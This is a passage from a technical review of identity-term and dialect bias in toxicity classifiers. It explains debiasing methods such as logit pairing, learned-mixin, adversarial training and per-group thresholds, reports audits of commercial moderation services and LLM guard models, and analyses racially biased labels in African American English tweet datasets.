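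|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.140 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

A small weight halved the counterfactual gap and slightly narrowed the gap in false negative rates. Larger weights nearly eliminated the counterfactual gap but widened the gap in false negative rates. For identity terms that were not on the training list, even the largest weight reduced the counterfactual gap only from 0.091 to 0.076.

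### Training alongside a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give a model less reason to learn a shortcut by supplying the shortcut during training. They first train a weak model that sees only the biased features, for example how many identity terms a comment contains. They then train the main model on the combined prediction

softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*),

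where *p* holds the main model's probabilities for "toxic" and "harmless", *b* holds the weak model's, and softmax rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. The number *g*(*x*), which is unrelated to the logit above, is how far to trust the weak model on comment *x*. The main model learns it during training, and the method is therefore called learned-mixin. Afterwards the researcher discards the weak model and uses the main model alone.

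Suppose the weak model gives a comment containing "gay" a 0.8 probability of being toxic, the main model gives it 0.5, and *g*(*x*) is 1. The combined probability is 0.8. If the comment is toxic, the correction to the main model's logit is proportional to 0.2, instead of 0.5 without the weak model. If the comment is harmless, the correction is proportional to 0.8. The main model therefore learns much more from comments where the word is misleading than from those where it predicts the correct label.

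Fixing *g*(*x*) at 1 can overcorrect. In one of Clark and colleagues' experiments, on a language task with three possible answers, the main model gave the answer suggested by a planted cue a probability of only 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. Letting the model learn *g*(*x*) raised this to 34.5%. In a toxicity classifier, the same overcorrection would make "gay" count as evidence that a comment is harmless, and the FNR for abuse of gay people would rise. The learned version can instead undercorrect, because the model can set *g*(*x*) to zero and absorb the bias. Clark and colleagues add a penalty to prevent this, but they tuned its strength on the test data, which inflates that version's results.

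The method needs a weak model that is good at exploiting the bias, and identity terms may be too rare for that. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, only 4.43% of the training tweets contained a neutral identity mention, and a weak model that saw only those mentions was 63% accurate. A program that never flagged anything would do about as well, because 54,000 of the 86,000 tweets were harmless. The researchers therefore used weak models that counted swear words, either alone or together with identity mentions. Neither version lowered the false positive rate on neutral identity mentions.

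### Removing or predicting the attribute

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which predicts the attribute from the main model's representation of a comment (the numbers it computes just before the score). The main model minimises

task loss − *λ* × adversary's loss.

In each training step, the adversary adjusts its weights to better predict whether a comment has some attribute, such as mentioning Muslims. The main model then adjusts its weights to score toxicity well while making the adversary's predictions worse. If half of the comments have the attribute, the adversary is ideally right only half the time by the end of training. Clark and colleagues describe this as a popular way to remove gender or ethnicity from a model's representations. It requires attribute labels but no word list, so it can also target indirect references such as "mosque", and attributes such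 as dialect. Liu and Avci object that adversarial training is unstable and reduces accuracy.

Removing every trace of an identity mention from the representation makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable when toxicity rates differ between groups. Suppose 28 of every 100 comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, and 8 of every 100 others. Without any trace of the mention, the classifier would have to flag the same share of both groups. Flagging 8 in 100 would miss at least 20 of the 28 toxic comments about homosexuality. Flagging 28 in 100 could catch them all, but would wrongly flag at least 20 of the 92 harmless comments in the other group. Training the adversary only on harmless comments avoids this conflict. To equalize false positive rates, the main model then has to remove the mention only from its representations of harmless comments.

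Multi-task training reverses the sign:

toxicity loss + *λ* × identity loss.

According to Attanasio and colleagues, Vaidya and colleagues (2020) train one model to predict both toxicity and the presence of identity terms. Training on both predictions updates a shared representation. A model that represents identity separately from toxicity might find it easier to distinguish "mentions Muslims" from "attacks Muslims". But the loss doesn't require this separation, so the model could recognise every identity term and still raise the toxicity score for each one.

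### Spreading attention without a word list

Attanasio and colleagues' own method does not need to know which groups matter. In models like BERT, each layer rebuilds the representation of every word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the text, and the weights are called attention. If the representation of "girl" draws almost entirely on "girl" itself, the surrounding words have little influence on how the model reads it. The method measures how widely a word spreads its attention with entropy,

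*H* = −Σ *a* log *a*,

where the *a* are the word's attention weights, averaged over the parallel parts of a layer and passed through softmax. The loss is

task loss − *α* × Σ (average *H* in each layer),

so training rewards attention to a wider context. In a four-word text, average weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 1.28, and equal weights give the maximum of 1.39. In each step, the model adjusts its weights to classify the text correctly and to bring that first figure closer to the second.

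On the English misogyny data, the average subgroup AUC for template sentences rose from 71.0% to 80.1%, slightly higher than with the SOC penalty, and F1 on ordinary tweets stayed at about 71%. On Italian data, the AUC rose only from 47.3% to 48.6%, and both figures are worse than random scoring. On a third dataset, of tweets about many groups, it rose from 69.4% to 74.3%.

Those AUCs don't show a problem with the classifiers' decisions. Because half of the templates are hateful, we can estimate the error rates from the published F1 scores, but only roughly, since the scores are averages over ten runs. For English misogyny, the FPR on templates stayed at about 57% and the FNR fell from about 25% to 14%. On the third dataset, the FNR fell from about 69% to 2%, but the FPR rose from about 26% to 93%. About 88% of the training tweets in that dataset are hateful, and the method seems to have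 produced a classifier that flags nearly everything, even though it ranks texts better than before. Attanasio and colleagues also report a 15% lower "false negative rate", but they describe false positives as hateful texts that a model misses, so their figure probably refers to harmless texts that the model wrongly flagged.

### Ignoring identity terms or using them in context

Logit pairing, adversarial training and Liu and Avci's penalty all push a model towards ignoring identity. The SOC penalty and the attention method discourage it from relying on a word in isolation but let it use the word in context. Learned-mixin also lets the main model learn from combinations of words that the weak model can't capture.

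The argument for ignoring identity terms is that if they have no effect on the score, a post about Muslims is guaranteed the same treatment as an otherwise identical post about Christians. Critics reply that a comment is sometimes hateful because of the group it names. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a model should match identity terms with the right context, and Liu and Avci concede that their classifier disregards a term even when someone uses it as an insult.

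The false negative rate (FNR) is the best test of this objection. The table compares ordinary training, an attribution penalty, and hiding the identity terms by deleting them or replacing them with a marker. Liu and Avci report errors as shares of all comments, so the rates in their row are estimated from those shares and the F1 scores.

| Test texts | Ordinary FNR | FNR with terms hidden | FNR with penalty |
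|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments with identity terms, Liu and Avci | 43% | 62% | 43% |
| Gab, Kennedy and colleagues | 33% | 40% | 31% |
| Gab, Purohit and colleagues | 42% | 44% | 34% |
| Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues | 46% | 43% | 46% |
| Stormfront, Purohit and colleagues | 42% | 44% | 48% |

Hiding the terms made the Wikipedia classifier miss far more abuse. The differences on Gab and Stormfront are mostly within the variation between training runs, which was up to eight points. Liu and Avci's penalty did not raise the false negative rate, although it makes the model nearly insensitive to identity terms. Perhaps most abuse in the Wikipedia comments contains other signs of toxicity, which the penalised model can still use. Liu and Avci suggest that hiding the terms may also remove other useful information.

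An average FNR can still conceal worse detection of a particular kind of abuse. To check for this, Garg, Perot and colleagues compared the ordinary model with one trained by logit pairing with a weight of 5. Among toxic comments that contain identity terms, the logit-pairing model missed 83 that the ordinary model had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model had missed. One author judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the specific group they named, but none of the 20 were. This supports the critics, but the toxicity of the other 56 did not depend on a specific group, so the penalty also weakened the detection of more general abuse.

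The counterfactual gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029 even though the penalty applied only to harmless comments, which should have let the model keep treating toxic ones differently. The penalty had made the internal representations of the identity terms so similar that the model could hardly tell the terms apart in any comment.

In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) take the opposite approach and give the model more information about how a comment uses an identity term. They keep the loss unchanged and extend BERT with two features. The first is whether the comment contains one of 25 identity terms, and the second is a subjectivity score from TextBlob, which ranges from 0 (factual) to 1 (personal opinion). The model trains on these features along with the text and learns how much each combination should affect the toxicity score. The idea is that somebody attacking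 a group usually expresses an opinion. In four datasets, the comments with identity terms that ordinary BERT correctly flagged as toxic were more subjective than the harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

SS-BERT had a higher F1 than ordinary BERT on all four datasets, by up to 2.43%, and beat Kennedy and colleagues' method by up to 1.91%. Most of the improvement over BERT came from fewer false positives. Subjectivity alone helped less than subjectivity combined with identity terms. Adding the SOC penalty made SS-BERT worse, which suggests that identity terms are useful evidence once a model has some information about context.

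Subjectivity is a crude proxy for context, though. "I love being a gay man" is subjective and harmless, while an invented crime statistic about immigrants sounds factual. Kennedy and colleagues give an example that their own method also fails on, a Gab post whose writer says that Donald Trump was criticised for a vulgar insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that Trump was only telling the truth. To recognise the prejudice, a classifier has to connect the two sentences and use background information about the places they mention.

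## Correcting a classifier without retraining it

Every method described so far requires control over training, which many platforms don't have. They send each comment to a commercial service that returns a score, or they give a language model a written policy and ask whether the comment breaks it. Providers usually reveal little about their models. *Lost in Moderation* examines five commercial services, and of their providers, only Amazon discloses what type of model it runs. A platform whose service over-flags can still change what it sends and how it uses the result.

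### Whether current systems still over-flag

*Lost in Moderation* reports an audit that sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. It breaks down error rates by the target label in existing datasets, which covers harmless texts as well as hateful ones. One of these datasets, ToxiGen, consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, so the false positive rate (FPR) on it measures how often a system flags harmless statements about those groups.

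Two other audits used the same dataset. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models. The table combines the results, though the commercial services were tested on 7,800 statements and the language models on only 200.

| System | FPR on ToxiGen | FNR on ToxiGen |
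|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation | 6% | 33% or 54% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% | 52% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16% | 64% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% | 36% |
| Twitch AutoMod | 2% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% |

(OpenAI's published FNR is 33%, but its published accuracy implies about 54%.)

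The three systems with the lowest FPRs miss more than 70% of the toxic statements, so a low FPR may only mean that a system rarely flags anything. AutoMod is the clearest case. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the group names with slurs in 110 hateful posts that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them. They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, many of them educational or empowering, using 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one. Because every sentence contained one of these hand-picked phrases, the result shows that AutoMod reacts to particular words, not that it blocks most talk about minorities.

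High flag rates need the same care. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of the harmless ToxiGen statements, but it also flagged 86% of harmless texts in a dataset of chatbot conversations, so it flags nearly everything. Mistral-7B is a more convincing example of over-flagging because it flagged 61% of the ToxiGen statements but only 27% of the conversation texts. One of the statements it flagged describes how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents.

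These language models date from 2023 and 2024. Hu also ran the newer GPT-5.4 mini, which flagged 9.7% of harmless texts and missed 19.4% of harmful ones, averaged over seven datasets. Guard models, language models trained specifically for moderation, flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless texts, compared with 33% for the general-purpose models. But ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful texts and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%, while the general-purpose models missed 18% on average. The guard results are averages over six datasets, of which only ToxiGen is mainly about identity.

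*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports flag rates separately for each group. A sentence counts as mentioning a group if it contains a listed gender or region word, or names a person whose gender or country of birth is in the database Wikidata. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences with transgender mentions and 21.5% of those with cisgender mentions. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. These are not false positive rates, because the sentences came from web pages without toxicity labels and an older filter had already flagged all of them. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged, but the sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the systems disagreed.

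*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of groups. They ran about 568,000 texts through Perspective API, OpenAI's and Google's services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They assigned texts to groups using template words, raters' labels, word lists or, for film and television summaries, Wikipedia or IMDb tags. For systems that return a decision, they divided each group's false positive rate (FPR) by the overall FPR. OpenAI's ratio for comments about non-Christian religions was 2.19. Its overall FPR on the comment datasets was about 20%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 44% of the benign comments about these religions.

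A regression on the harmless texts estimated each group's effect, controlling for the other groups and text length. Content about a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a wrong flag by about 3.1 for OpenAI, 3.8 for Claude and 5.4 for Llama Guard. LGBT content multiplied them by 1.7 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Llama Guard, and made no clear difference for Claude. Perspective API and Google's service return scores, so the researchers divided each group's median score on harmless texts by the overall median. Perspective API came closest to equal treatment overall, with worst ratios of 1.58 on the comments and 1.22 on longer texts such as film summaries. Google's worst ratios were 1.20 on the comments and 3.58 on the longer texts.

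Some of these errors are debatable. When Proebsting and colleagues read 50 supposedly harmless comments that OpenAI's service had flagged, they found biased speech against a named group in 23. If comments about minority religions contain more of these borderline remarks, the ratio partly reflects lenient labels. On Dixon and colleagues' templates, where every group appears in the same sentences, OpenAI's ratio for non-Christian religions dropped to 0.1. But that test is too easy for OpenAI's model, which was trained on similar templates.

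The finding about sexual orientation is better supported because it holds when the test changes. OpenAI's ratio for LGBT terms was 3.59 even on the templates. *Lost in Moderation* also compared minority terms with majority terms in about 35,000 pairs of otherwise identical sentences, and LGBT terms raised the score on every service.

The same swap test found little bias against Muslims in Google's service, even though it had a very high FPR on texts about them. This is possibly because the service gives high toxicity scores to mentions of every religion, which swapping one religion for another can't reveal. The words that contributed most to its false positives include "hindu", "mormon" and "christians".

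### A separate threshold for each group

A platform that receives scores can choose its own threshold, and the default may be a poor one. On ToxiGen, Perspective API had an AUC of 0.83 but an accuracy of only 62%, so a lower threshold would have caught much more abuse with a modest increase in false positives. Setting a separate threshold for each group can correct a difference between groups, which moving a single shared threshold does not.

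In the twelve invented comments from the discussion of ranking measures, harmless subgroup comments scored up to 0.65 and toxic ones at least 0.75. In the background, harmless comments scored up to 0.40 and toxic ones at least 0.50. Thresholds of 0.70 for the subgroup and 0.45 for the background classify all twelve correctly, which no single threshold can do.

This works because the classifier ranks comments perfectly within each group but scores one group too high. Surana's reweighted model improved in much the same way, by lowering the scores of whole groups, so a platform could probably have gotten a similar benefit from thresholds alone. If the classifier can't tell toxic from harmless comments within a group, a higher threshold reduces false positives only by missing more abuse.

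The main objection to using different thresholds for different groups is that two comments with the same score can get different decisions because of the group they mention. Whether this is unfair depends on why scores differ between groups. If using "gay" instead of "straight" adds 0.2 to every comment's score, a threshold 0.2 higher for comments containing "gay" means swapping the words won't change any decision.

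But the classifier in the earlier example gives 0.9 to any comment containing "prayers" or "idiots", and so over-flags comments about Muslims. A threshold of 0.95 for comments about Muslims brings their FPR to zero. It also lets through "Muslim drivers are idiots" while the platform still removes "Christian drivers are idiots", so the correction equalises one error rate by creating a new counterfactual gap. People could also exploit the higher threshold by adding an identity term to an insult.

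To apply a separate threshold to each group, the platform needs to know the group of every new comment at run time. A word list is enough if the groups are defined by words in the comment, but thresholds based on the author's race would require knowing or guessing that race. The platform also needs a rule for comments that mention two groups, and enough labelled comments to set each threshold. With 40 harmless comments about a group, an FPR of 5% is based on only two wrongly flagged comments. Some systems return only a decision, with no score to compare with a threshold, as Llama Guard and Claude did in the tests by Proebsting and colleagues.

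Hu recalibrated each model's scores by dividing its logits by a single number, chosen to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. This reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of the decisions, so recalibration is not a substitute for debiasing.

### Combining several classifiers

In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) leave existing classifiers unchanged and train a small model on their scores. The team, mostly at Google, used the open classifier Detoxify and two internal ones. Together, the three classifiers produce 34 scores for each text, for properties such as "threat", "insult" and "identity attack". A random forest converts these into four scores, for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence.

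To make the forest fairer, the researchers apply data-side methods to it:

1. They train an ordinary forest and calculate its average score for the harmless and the harmful texts about each group.
2. They add copies of the training texts with the identity swapped.
3. They resample the data so that a group appears more often if its harmless texts score high or its harmful texts score low.
4. They train a new forest on the result.

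Their bias measure is the variance of the scores across swapped versions of a text, averaged over all texts. For hate, this fell by 66%, but variance squares the differences, so a typical difference in score shrank by roughly 42%. The score for a question about advising someone who is coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while the score for a request for a letter threatening Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well the scores pick out hateful texts, fell by 1.8% on the original test texts and rose by about 14% on the swapped ones.

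Part of the improvement came from the new forest relying less on the "identity attack" and "sensitive topic" scores. These made up more than 70% of the ordinary forest's feature contributions for hate, and "identity attack" was especially high for harmless texts about Black people. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of resampling from that of the swapped copies, because the ordinary forest had neither. The researchers also don't report false positive rates at a threshold a platform might use.

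At run time, the forest uses only the three classifiers' scores, without the text or a group label, so it avoids the objection that comments with identical scores get different treatment. But it can't recover information that the scores have lost. If all three classifiers give a harmless comment about gay people the same scores as an insult, the forest has to treat the two alike. A platform would also pay for three classifiers on every comment, and might have to retrain the forest whenever a provider updates one of them.

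### Changing the prompt

A platform that uses a language model as its classifier can try to reduce bias by rewriting the prompt. It can add a few labelled examples, such as a harmless and a toxic comment about the same group, which may show the model that naming the group doesn't by itself make a comment toxic. It can also tell the model to be fair and to disregard which group a comment names. Or it can tell the model to check that its decision would stay the same if the comment were about a different group, for example a Christian bakery instead of a Muslim one.

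None of these three prompts needs a group label at run time. The examples require a small labelled set and make every query longer, while the fairness instruction adds only a sentence or two. The imagined swap takes one query instead of the two or more that a real swap takes, but the platform can't verify that the model made the comparison. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues test all three alongside methods that retrain the model.

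An instruction helps only if the model applies it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four language models on one written rule at a time. One rule prohibited offensive wording but exempted mild, joking or quoted uses. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 applied it correctly to 63% of comments and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57%. Both caught more than 90% of the violations, so most of their mistakes were false positives. The correct answers were derived from another model's ratings, and people checked only a sample of those ratings, so some of the apparent mistakes may not be real. A policy that permits reclaimed or quoted slurs relies on the same kind of exemption, although the study isn't about identity.

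Prompt experiments also need a control for wording. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, Hu found that paraphrasing the policy lowered Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate from 97% to 49%, and swapping the letters of the two answer options lowered it to 33%. Neither change mentioned fairness. If a fairness instruction reduces false positives by a similar amount, the cause may be the new wording rather than its meaning, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with several neutral paraphrases.

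### Rechecking texts whose scores depend on the group

Special prompts cost time and money, so a platform might want to use them only where they are likely to matter. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, propose a rule for choosing those texts. Their method, FairToT, replaces the group in a text with each group on a list and asks the language model for the probability that each version is implicit hate speech, meaning hate expressed without slurs or open abuse. It then calculates a risk,

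*R* = 0.5 × *S* / 0.25 + 0.5 × *E*,

where *S* is the variance of the probabilities across the versions, capped at 0.25. *E* measures how much a group's effect on the probability varies from one text to another, averaged over the groups. If *R* is at least 0.35, the model gets all the versions again with a longer prompt. The prompt tells it to confirm that they differ only in the group, judge the harm without considering the group, and give probabilities no more than 0.02 apart.

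The threshold of 0.35 is surprisingly high. In the paper's own example of bias, a sentence scores 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. The variance of these scores is about 0.006, which adds only 0.013 to the risk. The average *E* in the main experiments was never above 0.24, which would add at most 0.12. The total is far below the threshold, so the rule would leave this example uncorrected.

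For GPT-3.5 Turbo on tweets from extremist groups, the reported average variance fell from between 0.11 and 0.12 to about 0.0001 or less. But the longer prompt includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to successive answers so that they aren't all identical, and the variance of those three numbers is 0.000067. Many of the reported variances almost exactly match this value. They show that the model followed an instruction to give nearly equal numbers, which isn't evidence that it judged the texts better. In some runs the variance hardly differed between sentences, which suggests that the longer prompt was used on nearly all the sentences in the average. If so, the results provide little evidence about the benefit of using it only on selected texts.

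Ren and colleagues also tried leaving out either the examples or the three-stage reasoning. On the same tweets, the variance for GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed below 0.0002 in both cases. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and low variance doesn't imply it, since a model that always answered 0.5 would have a variance of zero. All the test texts were also implicit hate speech, so the experiments can't show whether rechecking reduces false positives.

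At run time, FairToT needs a list of groups, the position of the group's name in the text, a score for every version, and scores for other texts to calculate *E*. A platform that already has the scores for all the versions could average them instead. The average doesn't depend on which listed group the original comment named, so the counterfactual gap is zero without a second prompt. But as with blindness, the shared score may still be too high for a harmless comment.

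Using the model's own confidence to choose texts for a second look takes less work. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of the decisions to human reviewers. The error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17.3% on all texts. For Llama-3.1-8B it was still 33.2%, down from 46.4%, because that model often flagged harmless texts with high confidence. If a model confidently flags a harmless comment because it contains "gay", a reviewer who sees only the uncertain cases will miss the mistake, but swapping the word could expose it.

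## Dialect bias and biased labels

Swapping an identity term exposes bias only when a comment contains one. A harmless comment in African American English (AAE) may mention no group, and its dialect shows in spelling, vocabulary and grammar. For example, "I be tripping" describes a habit, and the two negatives in "ain't nobody" count as one. A researcher can hide "gay" from a classifier or penalise its influence, but no short list of words covers a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that double negatives like "ain't nobody" were the feature most likely to make language models continue AAE text in standard English, though that experiment did not involve toxicity.

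Dialect bias also affects a writer's posts on every subject, whereas a classifier that over-flags the word "Muslim" doesn't stop a Muslim user from posting freely about football. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as equally harmless.

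Labels are another difficulty, because raters often seem to mark harmless text in dialect as toxic. If labeled correctly, that text could balance a lopsided sample.

### Estimating dialect from neighbourhoods

Most studies of AAE and toxicity rely on one statistical model, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor presented in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They collected 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States posted in 2013. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the shares of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged each of the four shares over each user's tweets.

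The model has four vocabularies, one for each demographic group, and treats every word in a tweet as drawn from one of them. The probability that a word came from vocabulary *k* is proportional to

(frequency of the word in vocabulary *k*) × (*n*ₖ + 10*π*ₖ) / (*n* + 10),

where *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n*ₖ is how many of those currently belong to vocabulary *k*, and *π*ₖ is the group's share of the author's neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood therefore counts as much as ten words of text. The procedure goes through all the words 300 times, updating the vocabularies as it goes, and a tweet's AAE estimate is the share of its words that end up in the Black-aligned vocabulary.

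Suppose that only two vocabularies matter, and that a word is ten times as frequent in the Black-aligned one as in the white-aligned one. The tweet's ten other words are evenly split between the two. If the tweet's author lives in a neighbourhood that is 20% Black and 80% white, the odds that the word is Black-aligned are 10 × 7/13, or about 5 to 1. If the percentages are reversed, the odds are about 19 to 1. A distinctive word can outweigh the neighbourhood's demographics, so the model can recognise AAE from an author in a mostly white area.

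The results fit what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect its pronunciation, 30 were more typical of the Black-aligned vocabulary, and "iont" (for "I don't") was 931 times as frequent there as elsewhere. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with Black-aligned language as in those by users with white-aligned language.

The estimate is much weaker as a stand-in for race, since the dialect and the group only partly overlap. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. Sap and colleagues checked the estimate against tweets whose authors had stated their race and found a correlation of only 0.21 with being African American. Because the model processes each word separately, it should also have trouble with a sentence like "She at the library studying", where the only AAE feature is a missing "is".

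### Labels that depend on dialect

Sap and colleagues applied the dialect model to two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The Davidson dataset, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets collected by searching for terms from a hate speech list. The Founta dataset, from 2018, has about 100,000 and starts from a more random sample. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and ran both classifiers on new tweets, grouped first by estimated dialect and then by the race that the tweeters had reported in a survey.

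| Measure | Davidson dataset, "offensive" | Founta dataset, "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the raters' label and AAE | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Wrongly given the label: AAE, white-aligned test tweets | 46.3%, 9.0% | 26.0%, 4.5% |
| Average predicted probability: AAE, white-aligned new tweets | 38.7%, 18.5% | 24.6%, 11.4% |
| Average predicted probability: Black, white authors | 20.0%, 13.5% | 10.8%, 7.4% |

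The classifiers gave AAE tweets about twice the probability they gave white-aligned ones, but gave tweets by Black authors only about one and a half times the probability they gave tweets by white authors, partly because many Black authors don't write most of their tweets in AAE. No single word explains the correlations in the top row. Both remained when the researchers removed all tweets containing a given word and repeated this for each word. The exception was the Founta dataset's separate "hateful" label, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word ending in "-a", which is often friendly in AAE.

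These correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong, because a search for hate speech terms might bring in AAE tweets that really are offensive. To test whether the raters contribute to the correlations, Sap and colleagues had separate groups of crowdworkers judge a sample of 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race, inferred from that dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

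| Information given with the tweet | Could offend someone | Offends the rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Since the text was the same throughout, the raters' judgements depended on what they knew about the author. The effect of dialect on whether a tweet offended the rater personally was not statistically significant. But the instructions for the two informed groups also explained that the n-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, and the version about race included sample tweets with these words already marked as not toxic. Some raters may have been following instructions or trying not to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the raters were white. The experiment is good evidence that guidance changes labels, but weaker evidence that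 knowing the dialect is enough to change them.

Telling raters about authors can also backfire. Garg, Masud and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword" in their survey, because a prejudiced rater may use the information against the author. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) describe a 2022 follow-up in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

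The problem extends beyond two datasets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets and compared their predictions for users who write mostly in Black-aligned or mostly in white-aligned language. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset classified 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive. The one trained on the Founta dataset classified 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the other datasets, but the classifier trained on it still classified 2.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 1.2% of white-aligned tweets as sexist, so choosing raters for their expertise did not remove the difference.

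None of these tweets had toxicity labels, and the two groups use different words. The n-word ending in "-a", for example, was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contain the same word. Among tweets with "b*tch", the Founta classifier flagged more than 99% of both groups as either abusive or hate speech, but it chose the more severe label, hate speech, for 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. A classifier trained on tweets labelled for racism and sexism gives stronger evidence of bias. Among tweets with the n-word ending in "-a", it labelled 14.7% of the Black-aligned ones and 10.0% of the white-aligned ones as sexist. The word has nothing to do with gender, so something else in the Black-aligned tweets must have raised the scores.

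### When the test labels share the bias

Researchers usually split one labelled dataset into training and test sets, so the same raters' mistakes appear in both. Suppose raters have labelled 40 of 100 harmless AAE tweets as toxic. A classifier trained on similar labels flags those 40 and 10 of the other 60. Its true false positive rate (FPR) is 50/100, or 50%, but its measured FPR is only 10/60, or 17%, because the 40 mislabelled tweets count as correct detections.

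Suppose a debiasing method stops the classifier from flagging 30 of the 40 mislabelled tweets. The true FPR drops to 20%, but the measured FPR stays at 17%, the measured false negative rate rises and measured accuracy falls. By these measures, the method appears to have made the classifier worse without reducing its bias.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, argue that the measured FPR is still informative. If raters tend to overestimate the toxicity of AAE, the AAE tweets they labelled harmless very probably are harmless, and a classifier that flags them is adding to the raters' bias. The measured FPR is then a lower bound on the true one. This argument supports using FPR to detect bias, but not using accuracy or F1 to measure how much debiasing harms performance, since a method can lose points on either by correctly classifying tweets that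 raters mislabelled.

Another option is to test on unlabelled AAE tweets and assume they are all harmless. This avoids relying on raters, but it counts every correctly flagged insult as a mistake.

### Training the dialect out of a classifier

Xia and colleagues used both kinds of test to evaluate adversarial training in which the main model learns to hide a tweet's estimated dialect from the adversary. They counted a tweet as AAE if its AAE estimate was at least 80%. With the Founta dataset, the share of harmless AAE test tweets that the model classified as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. The share of 20,000 unlabelled AAE tweets classified as abusive fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Accuracy dropped from 81.2% to 80.3%, while F1 rose slightly.

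These gains are modest, and they may not have narrowed the gap between dialects, because the researchers report FPRs only for AAE tweets. The adversary also remained fairly good at recognising AAE. Its accuracy fell by at most 10 points during training, and trying to lower it further soon made the main model worse at detecting abuse.

On the Davidson dataset, adversarial training raised the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% on the AAE test tweets and from 23.7% to 24.3% on 20,000 unlabelled tweets. Raters had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones, and Xia and colleagues suspect that this is too few for a fair test. The 4.3-point rise there amounts to only about two tweets. But the small sample can't explain why the rate didn't fall on the unlabelled tweets. A likelier explanation is the training data. If nearly all its AAE tweets are also labelled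 toxic, the model has hardly any examples of harmless AAE from which to learn the difference between abuse and dialect.

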